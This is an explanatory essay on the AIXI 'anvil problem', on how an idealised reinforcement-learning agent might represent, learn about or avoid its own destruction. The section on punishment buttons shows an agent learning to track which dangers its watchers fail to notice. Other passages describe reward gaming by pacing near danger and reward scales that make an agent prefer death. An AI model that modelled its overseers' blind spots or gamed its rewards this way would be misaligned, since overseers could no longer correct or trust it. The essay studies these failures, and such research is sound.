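# Whether experience or priors can teach a Cartesian agent to avoid destroying itself

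## An agent that models the world from outside, and the anvil

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a formal standard for artificial general intelligence. No computer could finish the calculation it requires, but engineers could in principle judge a real design by how close it comes to the ideal. AIXI models the world as something outside itself, and critics argue that this creates a defect that unlimited computing power would not fix. If AIXI controlled a robot, they say, it might drop an anvil on the computer that runs it, because nothing in its model connects that computer to its own reasoning. The debate dates back to 2008, and much of it is about whether experience, or a good choice of starting assumptions, could teach such an agent not to destroy itself.

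### How AIXI learns and chooses

At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment and receives a percept, which consists of an observation (a camera image, say) and a numerical reward. Its only aim is to collect as much reward as possible. AIXI predicts percepts using a hypothesis class, the set of possible environments to which it gives some probability. The hypotheses are all the computer programs that take the agent's actions as input and print percepts as output.

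Before any percept arrives, AIXI gives each program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ. These starting weights, called the universal prior, heavily favour simple explanations but give every computable environment a positive weight. After each percept, AIXI eliminates the programs that predicted something else and divides the probability among the rest in proportion to their weights. It then calculates the reward to expect from each available action up to some horizon, assuming it will pick the best action at every later step.

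In an invented example, a robot controlled by AIXI can either sort blocks or drop an anvil on a metal case in the corner. AIXI considers three programs, unrealistically short at 3, 4 and 5 bits, with starting weights of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. The robot sorts a block and receives a reward of 2. The 3-bit program had predicted 0, so AIXI discards it, which leaves the 4-bit program with a probability of 2/3 and the 5-bit program with 1/3. Both predict another 2 for more sorting. If the anvil falls, the 4-bit program predicts a reward of 0 and the 5-bit program predicts 9, so dropping it has an expected reward of 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 9 = 3. With a horizon of one step, AIXI drops the anvil because 3 is more than the 2 it expects from sorting.

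That is sensible as a gamble, but the case in the corner holds the robot's computer. No further percept will arrive, and neither program allows for that.

### What makes the agent Cartesian

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. They mean that AIXI treats its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, as something that no event in the environment can overwrite. They repeat a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him. He may learn every rule of the game, including which moves kill his character, without ever expecting the game to harm him.

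*Embedded Agency* (2019) names this player Alexei and calls agents like him "dualistic", meaning that they stand outside their environment and interact with it only in set ways. A Cartesian agent is one whose model places its own reasoning outside the world and connects the two only through inputs and actions. In addition, none of AIXI's hypotheses can contain a complete AIXI, because they are all computable programs and AIXI is not computable.

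The alternative is a naturalized agent, whose hypotheses describe a world that contains the agent as a physical part. Building a theory of such agents is much harder than stating the idea. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) proposed what they described as the first formal measure of intelligence for agents whose environment computes them and can modify them. In their most extreme model, the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt it is useful as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

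### The charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and prominent critic of AIXI, made the charge in a blog comment of 15 March 2008. He predicted, as quoted in Fox's *Anvil Problem*, that AIXI and AIXItl "will at some point" each let an anvil fall on their own heads out of curiosity. AIXItl is a computable relative of AIXI that limits its computing time and the length of the programs it considers. Yudkowsky reasoned that neither agent can conceive of an outside event changing the structure of its own computations.

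A critic in an early forum exchange described a mechanism. Suppose a short program P computes the whole physical universe, including the robot. AIXI cannot use P alone as a hypothesis, because a hypothesis has to accept the agent's actions and return percepts. The simplest candidate is P plus code that overrides physics at the robot's output wires to write in the actions, and reads percepts from the input wires. Under this hypothesis, little changes if the anvil crushes the processor but spares the wires, because the actions never came from the processor.

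A defender answered that an agent which had studied its own hardware closely enough would favour a model in which its outputs arise from ordinary physics, with no override. The critic replied persuasively that if a program computes the robot's behaviour by itself and ignores the actions AIXI feeds it, every action earns the same reward in that program. The program may predict the percepts very well, but it cannot affect which action AIXI chooses.

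Rob Bensinger (2014) makes the charge most fully in *The Problem with AIXI*, a mock dialogue that sets out Yudkowsky's arguments and some of his own. Bensinger says that what AIXI would expect to see after the anvil lands depends on its past. If it has spent its life in a laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it has noticed grit on its camera lens, it might expect a smashed camera to give a clearer view. An AIXI that has learnt about its hardware might in effect treat itself as an immortal lump that a blow could free from its casing.

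Defenders of AIXI object that other learning agents share this ignorance. One of the specialists whose comments Bensinger gathered pointed out that any learning agent, humans included, may drop the anvil before it has learnt that doing so is bad. A commenter under the dialogue added that his own children would have come to harm long ago without parents to watch them. Bensinger accepts the comparison with children but thinks it misses the point. He argues that a newborn errs because it has seen too little, while AIXI errs because its prior is wrong, which more data of the same kind will not correct. He says his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one.

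That seems the right way to frame the dispute, and it is a more careful claim than Yudkowsky's, whose "will at some point" goes further than his argument supports. AIXI does not experiment out of curiosity, so it drops the anvil only if some surviving hypothesis predicts enough reward for doing so, as the 5-bit program did in the example. The critics have a reason to think that nothing in AIXI's definition prevents this. That is a serious complaint about a proposed ideal, but it does not prove that the agent destroys itself.

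### Representing, expecting and avoiding destruction

People on both sides speak of whether AIXI can "understand" death, and the word covers at least three separate abilities.

The agent might need a hypothesis in which it is destroyed. Bensinger says that AIXI can entertain "every physical hypothesis, but not every indexical hypothesis". It can describe a robot under an anvil in detail, but it cannot express that it is that robot. A commenter replied that he cannot grasp what it is like not to exist either. He knows only that he will no longer learn or act once he is dead, and he thought an AI would need to know no more than that. By that standard, AIXI may already be able to represent its destruction. Cole Wyeth, the first author of the 2025 paper, notes in the same thread that some programs in the hypothesis class run forever without printing another percept, so the standard definition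 allows hypotheses in which the agent's percepts end.

To avoid destroying itself, an agent must be able to represent an ending and also expect it from the right causes. An agent that predicts its percepts will end at the next full moon has represented death but has not learnt that anvils are dangerous. The probability it assigns to the ending also matters. Suppose we add to the robot example a program in which percepts stop once the anvil falls and reward is zero from then on, and let w be the probability of this program. Over one step, dropping the anvil has an expected reward of 3 × (1 − w), against 2 for sorting, so the robot holds back only if w is above one third. Over ten steps, sorting throughout brings 20, while dropping the anvil first and sorting afterwards brings 21 × (1 − w), so the robot holds back if w is above 1/21, a little under 5 per cent. A long horizon therefore lets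 a modest probability of death deter the robot. It helps much less if w is close to zero, and the critics argue that it will be, since programs without an ending are simpler.

Finally, the agent has to prefer to avoid its destruction. For AIXI, that depends on the rewards it expects from surviving and from dying. If every future reward is negative and death counts as zero, an agent that perfectly predicts its own death will choose the anvil.

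Defenders often claim only that AIXI would behave safely. Xia, the defender in Bensinger's dialogue, cares more about having a fear of death that guides behaviour than about the precise reason behind it. Human behaviour gives her view some support. Another commenter under the dialogue observed that people who believe death leads to a better place still wear helmets where heavy objects might fall, and go to hospital when they are ill. Hutter, by Wyeth's account, similarly argues that people believed in an immaterial soul for much of history and mostly got along fine.

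Bensinger still wants the agent to have true beliefs, for two reasons. First, a false belief that designers plant to produce one safe habit may lead to other delusions. Second, an agent that avoids only the dangers its programmers warned it about has no protection against those they did not foresee. The second reason is hard to dismiss for any agent with real freedom of action. The first is a prediction about how a very strange reasoner would behave, and Bensinger gives no worked example of it.

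### Who argued what, and when

Yudkowsky complained about AIXI's lack of a self-model on a mailing list in 2003 and again in his 2008 comment. In their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau studied agents patterned on AIXI whose code is part of the environment, which can read and write to it. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox objected in a 2012 chapter, which Fox quotes, that AIXI is defined to keep choosing the best action even after its hardware has been predictably destroyed.

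Bensinger published his dialogue, *The Problem with AIXI*, on 18 March 2014 as the sequel to an earlier post on the same theme. Xia is a fictional character, as she says in her opening lines, though readers sometimes take her for Hutter's spokeswoman. A shorter version of the dialogue repeats that her views are not necessarily his. AIXI's real defenders in 2014 were the forum's commenters and three anonymous AIXI specialists, one of whom called the dialogue good philosophy and far more thoughtful than the average criticism of AIXI. Some of the disagreement also turned out to be smaller than it had seemed. In the comments on another forum post, *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, an objector explained that he had disputed only the claim that AIXI's updating rule cannot learn such facts, and the post's author was glad to find common ground.

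Wyeth took up the defence about a decade later in a comment under Bensinger's dialogue. He reported, from conversation, that Hutter does not expect the anvil to matter in practice, because an agent will form a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, much as a person can see their own hand while writing. Wyeth added that he could not predict how Hutter would answer the dialogue itself. By late 2024, Wyeth had also proposed a modified AIXI that recomputes its own past choices and so can notice interference with them.

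The April 2025 paper is the nearest thing to a first-hand statement from Hutter. Wyeth and Hutter accept the description of AIXI as a dualist and say that a general intelligence would presumably need to be aware that physics governs its computations. They then test the most direct fix, which is to have the universal prior predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. For some sequences of actions, the modified agent fails to learn even an environment that returns each action as the next percept, although rescaling the probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment. It is unknown whether the agent would ever choose those sequences. Wyeth (2025) continued this work that July in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, and his next post in the series turned to a self-reflective AIXI.

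This exchange produced three replies to the anvil objection. The first is that designers can lower the agent's reward whenever it comes near harm, so that these pain signals teach it to keep away. The second is that the agent could infer what an anvil would do from small, survivable damage that disrupts its percepts and actions. The third is to build in caution from the start, through a prior that gives enough weight to hypotheses in which destruction is final. Critics answer all three by saying that the agent gets no second trial after a fatal mistake, so it has to be right about the anvil before one ever falls on it.

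## How such an agent can represent its own death, and what surviving teaches it

As Wyeth noted, the standard definition of AIXI allows programs whose percepts end, and an agent that knew the right one would avoid the anvil under ordinary rewards. This contradicts the bluntest version of the anvil objection, that AIXI has no hypothesis in which it dies. It is much less clear what AIXI can learn about death from having survived so far.

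### Programs that stop printing

Suppose a program prints a percept at each of the first hundred steps, then searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and prints its next percept only if it finds one. Nobody has found such a number or proved that none exists. If none exists, the program runs forever without printing again, and a history that follows the program has no 101st percept.

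Programs like this make AIXI's probabilities for the next observation sum to less than 1. Suppose AIXI has three candidate programs left, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The first predicts a lit room at the next step, the second predicts a dark room, and the third prints nothing more. AIXI then expects light with probability 1/2 and darkness with probability 1/4, which add up to only 3/4. Mathematicians call predictions that may sum to less than 1 a semimeasure, and those that sum to exactly 1 a measure. The missing 1/4 is called the semimeasure loss.

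AIXI inherited this gap from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, the source of the universal prior, and nobody designed it as a model of death. The theory uses semimeasures because no algorithm can pick out the programs that will keep printing. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) discuss a version of the prior that counts only programs with infinite output. A computer can approximate the ordinary prior's predictions through a series of guesses that eventually settles near the right answer, but it can't approximate this version's values even that way, although they are well defined. Excluding the programs that stop printing would therefore make an already incomputable ideal even harder to approximate.

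### Death as silence and death as a blank screen

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed reading the missing probability as the agent's estimate that it is about to die. In their definition, an agent dies at a given step if the environment produces no percept there. AIXI chooses each action from a history that ends in a percept, so if no percept comes, it has nothing further to act on. The probability of dying after a given action is the loss that follows it:

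L(history, action) = 1 − Σ ν(percept | history, action)

Here ν is the environment, and the sum runs over all possible next percepts. For any sequence of death probabilities, infinitely many semimeasures have exactly those losses.

They also define death as entering a death-state, which the agent cannot leave and in which it receives the same percept and reward at every step, whatever it does. The reward determines how bad the agent expects death to be, while the content of the percept makes no difference.

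One of the AIXI specialists whose comments Bensinger gathered had already argued informally that there is no real distinction between an end to all observations and an endless "black" or "nothing" with a fixed reward. The specialist added that it is a bit arbitrary which situations we call death. Martin and colleagues prove a precise version of the equivalence as their Theorem 5.

Any environment in which the agent might die without a signal can be turned into one that signals death by adding a "dead" percept, which the agent never sees while alive. At each step, the new environment sends this percept with a probability equal to the original's semimeasure loss. The percept comes with a reward of 0 and, once sent, repeats forever. All other percepts keep their old probabilities, so the new environment's predictions sum to 1. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because a policy's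 value is the sum of every possible future reward, each multiplied by its probability and by a discount for distance in time. The new environment adds terms to this sum, but each contains a reward of 0, and the old terms do not change.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it survives and has a 10% chance of dying at each step. Over two steps without discounting, its expected total reward is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The twin, in which the robot receives a dead percept with reward 0 after it dies, adds 0.1 × 0 and 0.19 × 0, so the total is still 1.71. If the dead percept's reward were −1, the total would fall to 1.42, so the equivalence holds only because that reward is 0.

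This condition also limits the specialist's remark that the blank might give a neutral reward or the worst possible one. AIXI does consider blanks of every computable kind. A blank that gives 0 affects its choices exactly as silence does, while one that gives the worst possible reward would make it far more careful. No agent can find out which is right while it is alive.

Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly. That seems fair if the agent's probabilities are accurate. Their conclusion supports the commenter under Bensinger's dialogue who thought an AI need only know that it would no longer learn or act.

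Theorem 5 also depends on how the value function adds up rewards. The proof uses a recursive value function, which counts everything the agent earns before it dies. Hutter's 2005 book used an older, iterative version, which Leike and Hutter point out is conditional on the agent surviving forever. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives an example in which an action earns a reward of 1 and the environment then ends. The iterative function does not count that reward, so the agent would prefer a tiny reward from an environment that continues. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also describes a value function under which the agent values only futures in which it lives forever.

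If every action carries at least a 10% risk of death, such an agent has no chance of living for ever, so all its plans are worth 0 and it has no reason to prefer sorting blocks to dropping anvils. The results below use the recursive function, which avoids this problem.

### How the reward scale decides the wish to survive

Martin and colleagues begin with an agent that knows the true environment and so has nothing to learn. They prove in Theorem 7 that this agent never takes an action that leads to certain and immediate death, provided that rewards are bounded and never negative, and that some available action has a value other than 0. An action that brings certain death has a value of 0 because no reward can follow it. Since rewards are never negative, the other action's value must be positive, so the fatal action is never the best choice.

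Theorem 8 covers the opposite case, where rewards are bounded and always negative. The agent then takes a fatal action whenever one is available, because staying alive has a value below 0 and death has a value of exactly 0. Martin and colleagues describe this as shifting the usual reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. The rewards must be strictly below 0, because an agent that could earn exactly 0 forever would be indifferent between that and dying.

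This is unusual in reinforcement learning, the field that studies agents which learn from rewards. Designers can normally add the same constant to every reward without changing what the agent does. Leike and Hutter note that this works if the environment is a measure. In a semimeasure, the constant changes the reward for every step the agent lives through, but the reward for death stays at 0. Multiplying every reward by a positive number still doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because 0 stays 0.

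Both theorems concern certain death. When the risk is smaller, the reward scale can change the agent's choice even if every reward is positive. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) illustrates this with a small "perilous" environment. Action 1 is safe and pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first step's reward is multiplied by 1/2, the second's by 1/4, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so an agent that knows the environment chooses action 1.

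Subtracting 0.6 from both rewards makes always choosing action 1 worth 0.4 and always choosing action 2 worth 1.4/3, or about 0.47. The agent switches to action 2, which kills it half the time, although both rewards are still positive and still differ by 1. Adding 10 to the original rewards instead makes the safe policy worth 11 and the risky one worth 4.

The reward range therefore gives designers some control over how much the agent wants to survive. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using that control as a safety measure. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it could improve itself into a superintelligence. They admit that a suicidal machine is itself a hazard and that it would be hard to give it a safe way to die. The scheme also assumes that the agent knows what would destroy it, which the anvil problem puts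 in doubt.

### What AIXI infers from being alive

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate the danger from its own history. For their results on learning, Martin and colleagues assume that the true environment is in the hypothesis class. If that environment is computable and completely safe, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to 0 with probability 1, whatever actions it takes (Theorem 9). This is the desired result, but something very similar happens when the environment is dangerous.

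In an invented example, an agent starts with even odds between two hypotheses, "safe" and "risky". They predict the same percepts, except that under "risky" there is a 10% chance of death at each step. "Safe" therefore gives the next percept a probability of 1 and "risky" gives it 0.9, so each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of "risky" against "safe" by 0.9. After 20 steps the odds are 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12 to 1, so "risky" has a probability of about 11%. After 50 steps it has about 0.5%. The agent's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step falls from 5% to about 1%, and then to about 0.05%, even if "risky" is true and the real chance is still 10%.

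Theorem 10 generalises the example. Any risky environment has a safe counterpart, made by scaling up the percept probabilities at each step until they sum to 1 (Solomonoff normalisation). If the hypothesis class contains both environments, the odds of the risky one against the safe one never rise, whatever the history, and they fall each time the agent survives a step that carried a risk of death. Martin and colleagues think AIXI's hypothesis class is large enough to make it a mild assumption that both are included. Only the agent's death could favour the risky environment, and the agent learns nothing from that. An agent that survives many risks therefore becomes confident that its environment is safe faster than one that has taken few.

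By Theorem 11, if the true environment is computable and risky, then for any sequence of actions, AIXI's estimated probability of death at the next step tends to 0 with probability 1, however large the true risk is. The proof relies on the universal prior, so unlike the other theorems, this one does not extend to agents that mix some other collection of environments.

As stated, Theorem 11 has almost no content when the risk is constant. An agent that faces a 10% risk of death at every step is certain to die eventually, so its estimates of that risk have no limit to approach. But the proof also puts a finite bound on the total squared difference between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe counterpart. The bound depends only on the length of the counterpart's shortest description, and it holds for the counterpart's typical histories. When the risk is constant, these are the histories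 a lucky survivor sees. The longer such an agent survives, the closer its estimate comes to 0.

Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, since AIXI only ever experiences histories in which it is alive. AIXI's beliefs in the example are still well calibrated. If 1,000 agents start in safe worlds and 1,000 in risky ones, then after 20 steps all of the first group and about 122 of the second are alive. About 11% of the survivors are therefore in a risky world, which matches the probability each of them assigns to being in one. The 122 are badly overconfident, but they could not have learned this from their evidence. A naturalized agent with the same two hypotheses and the same history would also arrive at 11%, so although overconfidence from survival is a real danger for AIXI, it does not come from being Cartesian.

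### Actions the agent has never taken

An agent's survival is evidence only about the actions it has taken. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that offers two actions. One is always safe and always returns the same percept, and the other is a jump off a cliff, which kills the agent at once. They argue that AIXI never jumps. An environment with the cliff and one without it predict the same percepts for the actions AIXI takes, so it never has a reason to lower the probability of the cliff. They conclude that "AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". It becomes sure that it will survive the actions it takes (on-sequence), but may remain convinced that some other action would kill it (off-sequence).

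By Theorem 7, an agent that knows about the cliff never jumps, but the argument moves too quickly from that agent to AIXI, which does not know about the cliff. If AIXI began with very little probability on the cliff, it might jump on the first step. The example shows that AIXI can keep an aversion to jumping that it already has, but gives no reason to think AIXI would acquire one.

We can see the same thing by adding a third hypothesis to the earlier example. Under "button", everything is safe except a red button, which is certain to kill the agent if pressed. Under "risky", pressing the button carries the usual 10% risk, and under "safe" it does nothing. The three hypotheses start with equal probability, and the agent never presses the button.

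| Steps survived | "Safe" | "Risky" | "Button" | Estimated chance of death at the next step, button left alone | The same, if it presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.3% | 37% |
| 20 | 47% | 6% | 47% | 0.6% | 48% |
| 50 | 50% | 0.3% | 50% | 0.03% | 50% |

As the agent survives, it grows more confident about its ordinary routine and more wary of the button. Survival lowers the probability of "risky", and "button" and "safe" gain equally from that loss. The odds of "button" against "safe" stay at 1 to 1 because the two hypotheses disagree only about an action the agent has not taken. If the odds had started at 1 to 1,000, they would also have stayed the same.

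An anvil that has never fallen on the robot's computer is much like the button. Suppose two programs make the same predictions about sorting blocks, but the fall ends all percepts in one and is harmless in the other. Sorting blocks never changes the odds between them, because only a percept on which they disagree could do that. Without such a percept, the robot can stay safe indefinitely only if its prior gives the fatal program enough weight, and the critics expect the prior to favour the harmless one.

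### Missing probability as ignorance

The results so far assume that missing probability means death. Hutter, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, has since questioned this assumption with Wyeth. In *Value Under Ignorance*, they say they know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. When a program stops printing, we can take this literally, as a hypothesis that the interaction ends, or we can treat the program as a predictor that has run out of predictions. The program that gets stuck looking for an even number looks much more like a failed predictor than a hypothesis that the agent will die.

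Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next. In the example with the lit and dark rooms, AIXI gave light 1/2 and darkness 1/4, and had 1/4 left over. The missing quarter could belong to either, so the probability of light lies anywhere from 1/2 to 3/4. AIXI then has a family of probability distributions, called a credal set, and needs a rule for making decisions with it. Wyeth and Hutter study a rule based on the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities do not add up to 1. Here, the rule judges each policy by the least favourable distribution in the family, which assigns the missing probability to the worst possible future.

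If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst possible future gives a reward of 0 at every step. This future has the same value as the death-state in Theorem 5, so Wyeth and Hutter recover the standard value of every policy. An agent that is pessimistic about what it does not know then makes the same choices as one that believes it might die.

This agreement fails when 0 is not a possible reward. In the perilous environment the lowest reward is 1, so the pessimist assumes that it will go on receiving at least 1 per step even after the interaction ends. Wyeth and Hutter note that this raises the value of always choosing action 2. The value works out to 4/3 instead of 2/3, which is more than the 1 available from playing safe. The agent therefore avoids action 2 if the gap is interpreted as death and chooses it if the gap is interpreted as ignorance, which makes the ignorance interpretation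 dangerous here for an agent that can die.

With negative rewards the reverse happens, because the worst future gives the lowest reward forever. An action followed by certain silence then looks at least as bad as any other, so the suicidal preference of Theorem 8 disappears. More generally, adding a constant to every reward no longer changes the agent's choices, because it changes the value of every infinite future by the same amount. This removes a peculiar feature of the death reading, but designers can no longer use such a constant to adjust how much the agent wants to survive.

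Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. The pessimistic value function is easier to compute in one technical sense, but they say this does not directly improve the known approximations to AIXI. They also suggest that some form of normalisation might be philosophically justified. The usual form, Solomonoff's, roughly ignores any program that has stopped making predictions and rescales the rest. An agent that reasoned this way would always be certain of another percept, so the critics' original charge would be true of it.

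The ignorance reading also changes what the learning results mean. The arithmetic of Theorem 10 still holds, since a program that leaves probability unassigned loses relative weight whenever a percept arrives. But on this reading AIXI is losing confidence in programs that failed to predict what it then saw, which is no cause for alarm. Whether AIXI becomes overconfident about its survival therefore depends partly on whether the missing probability represented a chance of death in the first place.

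### Why a predicted ending is not enough

Even on the death reading, AIXI can expect its percepts to end without connecting this to the metal case in the corner. For example, three different programs all fit the history of a robot that has only sorted blocks. In the first, percepts stop when something crushes the case; in the second, when the robot lets go of any heavy object, wherever it lands; and in the third, when the arm reaches above a certain height. Only the first program would make the robot protect the case, and the robot's history does not favour that program over the others.

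The formalism represents death as an event in the environment. Wyeth and Hutter explain in their paper on embeddedness failures that the probability gap exists because the interaction may stop at some point. When AIXI predicts its death, it predicts that the environment will stop replying, and its policy would still produce an action if a reply came. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also allows for a gap on the agent's side. A policy can fail to produce an action, and the agent is then assumed to have ceased to exist, which is a different event from the end of the world around it. AIXI cannot represent such a failure because its hypotheses describe only how the environment responds to actions.

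This need not affect what AIXI does. If it gave enough probability to the program in which percepts stop when the case breaks, it would protect the case as carefully as a naturalized agent would. But a naturalized agent could have a reason to believe its percepts would stop before any accident happened, because it could discover that the case contains the machinery that produces its choices. Even if AIXI opened the case, traced every wire and predicted exactly how the parts would shatter, it would still have to treat the claim that its percepts would then end as a separate guess about the environment.

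## Learning from pain signals

A robot could keep away from the anvil without ever working out what the metal case contains, as long as it had learnt that carrying heavy objects towards the case lowers its reward. Xia makes this reply early in Bensinger's dialogue. She cites Hutter's suggestion that a person watch AIXI's decisions and press a button to reward the right ones, and she adds that a punishment button would work in the same way. Her reply has three premises and a conclusion:

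1. A dangerous act gives some warning before it becomes fatal.
2. The warning lowers the agent's reward.
3. The agent generalises from the warnings it has received to acts it has not tried.
4. It therefore expects the fatal act to earn less than the alternatives, and avoids it.

The agent does not have to understand death for this to work, or know which objects make up its body.

Suppose the robot normally earns a reward of 0.5 per step, but its designers cut this to 0.4 whenever it carries something heavy within two metres of the case, and to 0.2 within one metre. After the robot has strayed close a few times, AIXI has discarded every program that predicted 0.5 there. In many of the simplest programs left, the reward keeps falling as the robot gets closer, so AIXI expects almost no reward for holding the anvil over the case and goes back to sorting blocks. The pain signals protect the robot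 only by lowering the reward AIXI expects for approaching the case. They don't teach AIXI what would happen if the anvil fell. A program in which the fall ends all percepts and one in which it does no harm can predict the same pain signals, so their relative odds have not changed.

Xia also proposes rewarding AIXI for each move away from the rim of a volcano. But the essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes a warning, which it traces to lecture notes by Lenhart Schubert, that an agent rewarded for avoiding injury would seek out danger to enjoy the return to safety. If a step back from the rim earns 1 and a step towards it still earns 0.2, pacing back and forth averages 0.6 per step, more than the 0.5 for sorting blocks. To prevent this, designers would have to make the penalty for approaching the rim at least as large as the reward for leaving it.

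A pain signal can come from a person pressing a button, or from sensors that lower the reward directly when they register heat, pressure or strain. Bensinger's objections are mostly about the person, but Wyeth had sensors in mind when he defended pain signals in a later discussion. A critic told him it could be hard to explain to AIXI what "its body" is. Wyeth answered that engineers have to choose some reward mechanism anyway, and that they can fit a robot with pain sensors without defining its body for it. The critic accepted this and added that AIXI could receive pain signals long before it learned what they meant.

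Wyeth would let the sensors either give a negative reward or reduce a positive one. The second option is safer, because negative rewards can make an agent prefer death. If a faulty sensor subtracted 1 from the robot's reward of 0.5 at every step, and the robot came to understand death, it would have a reason to drop the anvil.

### Dangers that give no warning

Some dangers give no warning before they destroy the agent. Bensinger grants that if a robot's job is to cure cancer, designers can punish it for going anywhere near a cliff. But a robot that rescues mountain climbers has to work at the edge, where a single wrong movement could destroy it.

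Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 0.1 for each step within a metre of the edge, and a rescue takes 50 such steps and adds 20 to its reward. The penalties total 5, so the robot attempts the rescue. Near the edge, the penalty is the same whether the robot steps on firm ground or loose rock, so it doesn't help the robot choose where to step, which is its most important choice.

Xia answers that AIXI could first practise on survivable damage to its hardware. A commenter on the dialogue replied more bluntly that sudden dangers are a problem for all agents. That is true, and a naturalized robot that could not recognise loose rock would also fall. But the robot would know how much it could lose and could be careful in proportion, whereas AIXI knows only the penalty its designers assigned to the edge. The objection most weakens the first premise, and the anvil is a good example because a raised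 anvil causes no pain unless somebody has arranged for it to.

### Whose idea of danger the agent learns

Bensinger also objects that a punishment button teaches AIXI what its programmers think is deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. Faced with an exotic threat, AIXI might correctly predict that nobody will notice it or press the button. Xia is indignant at the suggestion that AIXI can't generalise. She says that if AIXI is shown eight deadly things that hurt more as they come closer, it will predict the ninth very well.

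Her confidence in AIXI's predictions is justified, but here they may work against the designers, because the better AIXI predicts its trainers, the more exactly it learns which dangers they miss. Suppose that in one program the reward falls whenever the case is in danger, and in another it falls whenever a watcher sees that the case is in danger. The second program is 10 bits longer, so AIXI begins by favouring the first by 1,024 to 1. One day the robot carries a strong magnet past the case, and nobody realises that this is dangerous. The first program predicted a punishment, so when none follows, AIXI discards it and favours the second. A program in which the watchers press the button at random in 99% of dangerous situations would still be possible after one missed punishment, but it would become less probable relative to the second if they kept missing magnets.

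The commenter who called sudden dangers a problem for all agents also defended the training by appealing to simplicity. He argued that a world model that amounts to "don't damage your body" is much shorter than one in which fire, lava, acid and sharks are bad for you but dropping an anvil on your head is good. He challenged the critics to explain where a program with a pot of gold in the lava would come from, and how it would outweigh all the others. The universal prior lends his argument some support. If an exception for anvils takes 10 extra bits to write, the program that contains it starts with less than a thousandth of the weight of the plain rule.

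However, "your body" is a short phrase in English but not a short program, because the program would have to pick out the arm, the camera and the case in the corner as parts of one thing. If the robot's only pain has come from sensors on its arm, a program in which reward falls when those sensors register a blow fits the history just as well and is probably shorter. That program doesn't refer to the case, so it treats the anvil as harmless without needing an exception. The commenter's argument works well for a new danger that would hurt the arm. To extend it to the computer, the designers would have to put sensors on the case too and let the robot knock it gently.

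### How large a punishment has to be

Small, temporary punishments may not deter an agent that thinks a better reward might follow. Bensinger imagines AIXI suspecting that there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff. It might jump to find out, because nothing has taught it to avoid an endless reward of zero.

Suppose the robot has 10,000 steps left and expects a reward of 0.5 from each, or 5,000 in all. It assigns probability q to earning 1 per step after a jump, or 10,000 in all. Otherwise it expects to keep earning 0.5 per step, because it does not expect to die. Before any punishment, jumping is therefore worth q × 5,000 more than staying put, which is 50 if q is 1%. The robot will then jump even if it expects a punishment of 10 for doing so, and only an expected punishment of more than 50 would reliably deter it.

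The punishment has to grow with the number of steps left. With a million steps left, the same 1% is worth 5,000, so a punishment that protects the robot near the end of its life would fail near the beginning. Bensinger suggests that the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward the agent could still earn. In the 10,000-step example, a punishment of 5,000 deters the robot at any q below 100%.

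If rewards run from 0 to 1, the most the designers can take away at any step is the 0.5 the robot would have earned. A punishment of 50 therefore lasts 100 steps, and a punishment of 5,000 means no reward for the remaining 10,000 steps, which the robot values the same as the death-state with reward 0. To be sure of deterring the robot, the designers would have to make it expect something as bad as death, which they can't demonstrate in training without using up its whole life. A small probability of real death would do just as well. If the robot assigned a 1% chance to the jump ending all its rewards, its expected reward from jumping would fall by 50, exactly cancelling the lure.

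Designers can only impose shorter punishments and hope that AIXI extrapolates from them. Bensinger doubts that it will, because every punishment in its past has eventually stopped. He asks us to imagine being burned and cut in implausible ways while trying to make toast one morning, and then to estimate the probability that trying again will end the universe. The comparison explains well why pain would not teach AIXI to expect an end to everything. It is less effective against Xia's reply, because someone burned five times by a toaster will avoid it without expecting the universe to end.

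Xia first suggests punishments that rise towards infinity at the cliff edge. Bensinger answers that this invites Pascal's mugging, where a tiny probability of unlimited loss can determine every choice, so Xia settles for a very large but bounded punishment. He warns that fear of it might still dominate the agent's behaviour. A robot that expects to lose 5,000 by going over the edge will refuse a nearby job that it thinks carries a 1% risk of falling, unless the job earns at least 50. But a naturalized robot with 5,000 still to earn would require the same gain to accept a 1% risk of death. The large punishment makes the robot too timid only if the robot overestimates the risk or expects the punishment in safe places.

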